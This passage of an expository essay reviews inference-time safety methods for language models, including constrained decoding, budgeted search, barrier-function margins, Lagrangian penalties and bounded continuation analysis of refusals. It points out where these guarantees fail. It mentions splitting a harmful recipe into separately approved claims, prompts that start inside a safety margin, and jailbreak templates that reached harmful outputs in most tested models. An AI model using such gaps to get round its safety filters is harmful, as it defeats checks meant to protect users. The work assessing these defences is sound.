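A mask can also make valid output worse. Suppose a model begins with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and writes a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 99% of the time after B. Without a mask, only 1.5% of its valid outputs begin with A. With the mask, 60% do, because both openings have some valid ending, and after A the software forces a valid ending that had only a 1% chance without the mask. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking can distort output in this way. Correcting the distortion would require weighting each token by the kind of value that VGB's verifier estimates.

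Such rules are limited mainly by what they can express. The software can keep a particular password out of an answer by tracking how much of the password the model has just written, but the model could still write it backwards. The payment agent can't send $5,000 in one command, but it can send $999 to the wrong supplier on the list. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that its method could produce "syntactically valid but malicious tool calls".

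It still makes sense to put as much of a safety requirement as possible into rules like these. A payment limit is easy to express this way, but a ban on helping with fraud is hard to express because whether text helps with fraud depends on what it means and what someone intends to do with it.

### Almost surely safe decoding

Formal proposals for safety at the level of meaning generally replace "harmful" with a score from a trained model. For an answer that counts as safe when its score is acceptable,

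$$P(\text{harm})\ \le\ P(\text{bad score})+P(\text{harm despite a good score}).$$

A theorem about the score can reduce the first term to zero. The second term depends on what the scoring model misses. *C-SafeGen* (2026), for instance, splits an answer into claims, requires a guardrail model to approve each one, and backtracks when the model isn't confident enough. If the four steps of the poison recipe were separate claims, each could pass.

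Ji and colleagues use a cost model to score each new token. They give every answer a cost budget $d$ and add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. With a cost of $c_t$ at step $t$ and a discount $\gamma$, it changes by

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

If the budget runs out, the answer receives an infinite penalty. Their theorem is that if the best policy for this problem has a finite expected penalty, its answers stay within the budget *almost surely* (with probability 1). This is because any positive probability of an over-budget answer would make the expected penalty infinite. This guarantee is stronger than the usual constraint on average cost.

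The theorem assumes that a policy with a finite expected penalty exists. It also applies only to the best policy, but InferenceGuard, the software Ji and colleagues built, just searches for good answers. It generates 128 candidate passages of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and continues from them. A critic predicts whether each unfinished answer will stay within the budget. If no candidate looks safe, the software tries once more with different tokens, then continues with what it has.

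| Model | Within budget, ordinary generation | Within budget, InferenceGuard | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.5% | 91.0% | 1.1 s → 71 s |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.9% | 100% | 1.2 s → 39 s |

This is a large improvement, but 9% of Alpaca's answers still went over the budget. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so the table doesn't show how many answers were actually harmless. Choosing low scores from 128 candidates may favour passages that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

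Staying within the budget does not guarantee that answers are useful. One method in the comparison kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within the budget by using the cost model to choose each token, but the average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and the published examples are barely grammatical fragments.

The theory also assumes that costs are never negative. The average cost scores for InferenceGuard's answers were below zero, so unless the software clips such scores, harmless text could restore budget that harmful text had used. If costs are never negative, used budget cannot be restored. Ji and colleagues therefore did not add the budget tracker to methods that commit to one token at a time, which cannot recover once the budget is gone. InferenceGuard can drop a bad candidate and continue with another. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

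### Keeping a distance from the threshold

A system can obey a limit while staying so close to it that a small error would cause a violation. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) adapt a technique from control engineering to keep a language model further from the limit. They describe the model's computation as a set of points, one per token, that move continuously as the text passes through the network's layers. A classifier gives the last point a toxicity score, and $h$ is the distance between this score and the highest one allowed.

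Their filter adjusts the representation of the first token as little as it can while keeping $h$ above a margin $\varepsilon$. It relies on a *barrier Lyapunov function*, such as

$$V(h)=\log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $\varepsilon$. The filter keeps $V$ finite, so $h$ can't reach the margin. If $h_c$ is a target distance larger than $\varepsilon$, the theorem guarantees

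$$h(t)\ \ge\ \min\{h(0),\,h_c\}\ >\ \varepsilon .$$

The guarantee requires a smooth classifier and a filter that acts continuously and can make changes of any size. A change to the first token must be able to affect the last token's score. The guarantee covers only the region where this has been verified for the particular model, and it no longer holds if the computation leaves that region. The prompt must start outside the margin and must not be approaching it too quickly. An attacker could look for prompts that start inside the margin, and the method has no fallback for those.

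The filter was tested on a tiny simulated network in which two tokens move on a circle, with a margin of 0.1 and a target distance of 0.3.

| Result | Earlier filter without a margin | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed the threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that crossed it under an adversarial disturbance of 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that crossed it under an adversarial disturbance of 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
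| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |

Even without a disturbance, the new filter let 2 of 150 runs inside the margin. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation updated the filter at intervals instead of continuously.

The paper's theorem concerns an idealised network and a classifier's score, and the paper makes no claim about real language models. "Time" in its model is the passage through the layers, so the theorem also doesn't follow an answer from one written token to the next. The paper does show how a guarantee can carry over from one classifier to another. If a smooth substitute never differs from the original classifier by more than $\eta$, a margin of $\varepsilon$ on the substitute leaves a margin of at least $\varepsilon-\eta$ on the original. Extending the guarantee from a score to actual harm would require the same kind of bound on the classifier's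 errors for every possible text.

### A penalty calibrated to an average

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Lagrangian approach from safe reinforcement learning without retraining the model. Its method, LARA, subtracts a penalty for harm from each answer's helpfulness score and calculates the size of the penalty from a set limit on harm.

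Let $r$ be the helpfulness score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, $c$ its cost, and $\lambda$ the penalty. Chittepu and colleagues prove that for a given $\lambda$ the best policy reweights the original model's answers according to

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Increasing $\lambda$ never raises this policy's expected cost, so the software can find the smallest sufficient penalty by binary search.

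They calibrated $\lambda$ on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. For each test prompt, they then generated 20 answers and kept the one with the highest value of $r-\lambda c$. The table shows results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Lower costs mean less harm.

| Highest average cost allowed | Calibrated penalty $\lambda$ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
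| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The method met every budget that the original model could meet. This table is better evidence for the calibration than the theorem that bounds the error in $\lambda$. With 20 answers per prompt, that theorem can apply only if $\beta$ is more than about 1.65 times the largest possible magnitude of $r-\lambda c$.

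The guarantee covers only the average cost over all prompts. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +5 average −4, so the system can meet a budget of −4 while a tenth of its answers are seriously harmful. Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA as a heuristic for methods that choose one token at a time, and even the guarantee on the average does not apply to these methods.

The result also depends on which model rates the harm. A separately trained cost model rated the selected answers as much less harmful with the calibrated penalty than without one, but GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised models), so its ratings may have reflected overall quality. This explanation is reasonable, but the two models' ratings still conflict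 on whether the penalty made the answers safer.

### How much harm a refusal can hide

A model that refuses a request when it always picks the most probable token may still have a high chance of answering harmfully when it samples. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, developed *bounded continuation analysis* to measure this chance. The method makes good use of the software's access to every token's probability, but it doesn't prevent harm.

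The software builds a tree of possible continuations from the prompt. At each point it keeps the most probable tokens until they cover a share $\alpha$ of the probability, or until it has kept $k$ of them. It stops after $L$ tokens, and a language model labels each finished branch as harmful or safe. The probability of a branch is the product of its token probabilities.

Let $H$ be the total probability of the harmful branches, $S$ that of the safe ones, and $D$ the probability that the software discarded along the way. These add up to 1. In the extreme cases, all of the discarded text is safe or all of it is harmful, so

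$$H\ \le\ P(\text{harm within } L \text{ tokens})\ \le\ H+D .$$

For example, if the software finds 5% harmful and 60% safe text and discards 35%, the true probability lies between 5% and 40%.

Kapoor and colleagues used $\alpha=0.99$, $k=2$ and $L=8$. If two tokens always covered 99% of the probability, the branches would retain at least $0.99^8\approx92\%$, and the interval would be at most 8 percentage points wide. But this guarantee fails whenever reaching 99% takes a third token, because the software keeps only two. If two tokens covered only 80% at each step, the software would discard 83% of the probability in total, and the interval could be as much as 83 percentage points wide.

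They tested four models on 100 harmful requests, first as written and then with 18 jailbreak templates. All four models refused every unmodified request when they always picked the most probable token. The second column below gives the probability of a harmful answer found for the unmodified requests, and the third gives the highest found for any template. The last column shows how often at least one template produced a harmful answer in sampling.

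| Model | Found, original requests | Found, worst template | Requests with a successful template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Mistral's refusals were thus much more fragile than the other models', and testing only the most probable answers would not have revealed this. However, these figures are the lower ends of the intervals. Although Llama's figure is 0.002, more than 0.2% of its possible continuations could be harmful, because the discarded part could contain more harmful ones.

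The scores are still useful for finding weak spots. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and used a different classifier to evaluate them. Prompts with a higher probability of harm in the tree tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model.

Eight tokens are enough for an opening such as "Sure, here is how to", but not for most harmful instructions. The chemistry answer would count as safe because the poison appears about 1,000 tokens later. With two choices per step, a tree of 8 tokens has at most 256 branches, but one of 40 tokens could have over a trillion. Even a complete tree would give only the probability that the judge labels the text harmful. If the judge misses one kind of harm, it can miss it in every branch, and the interval won't reflect that error.
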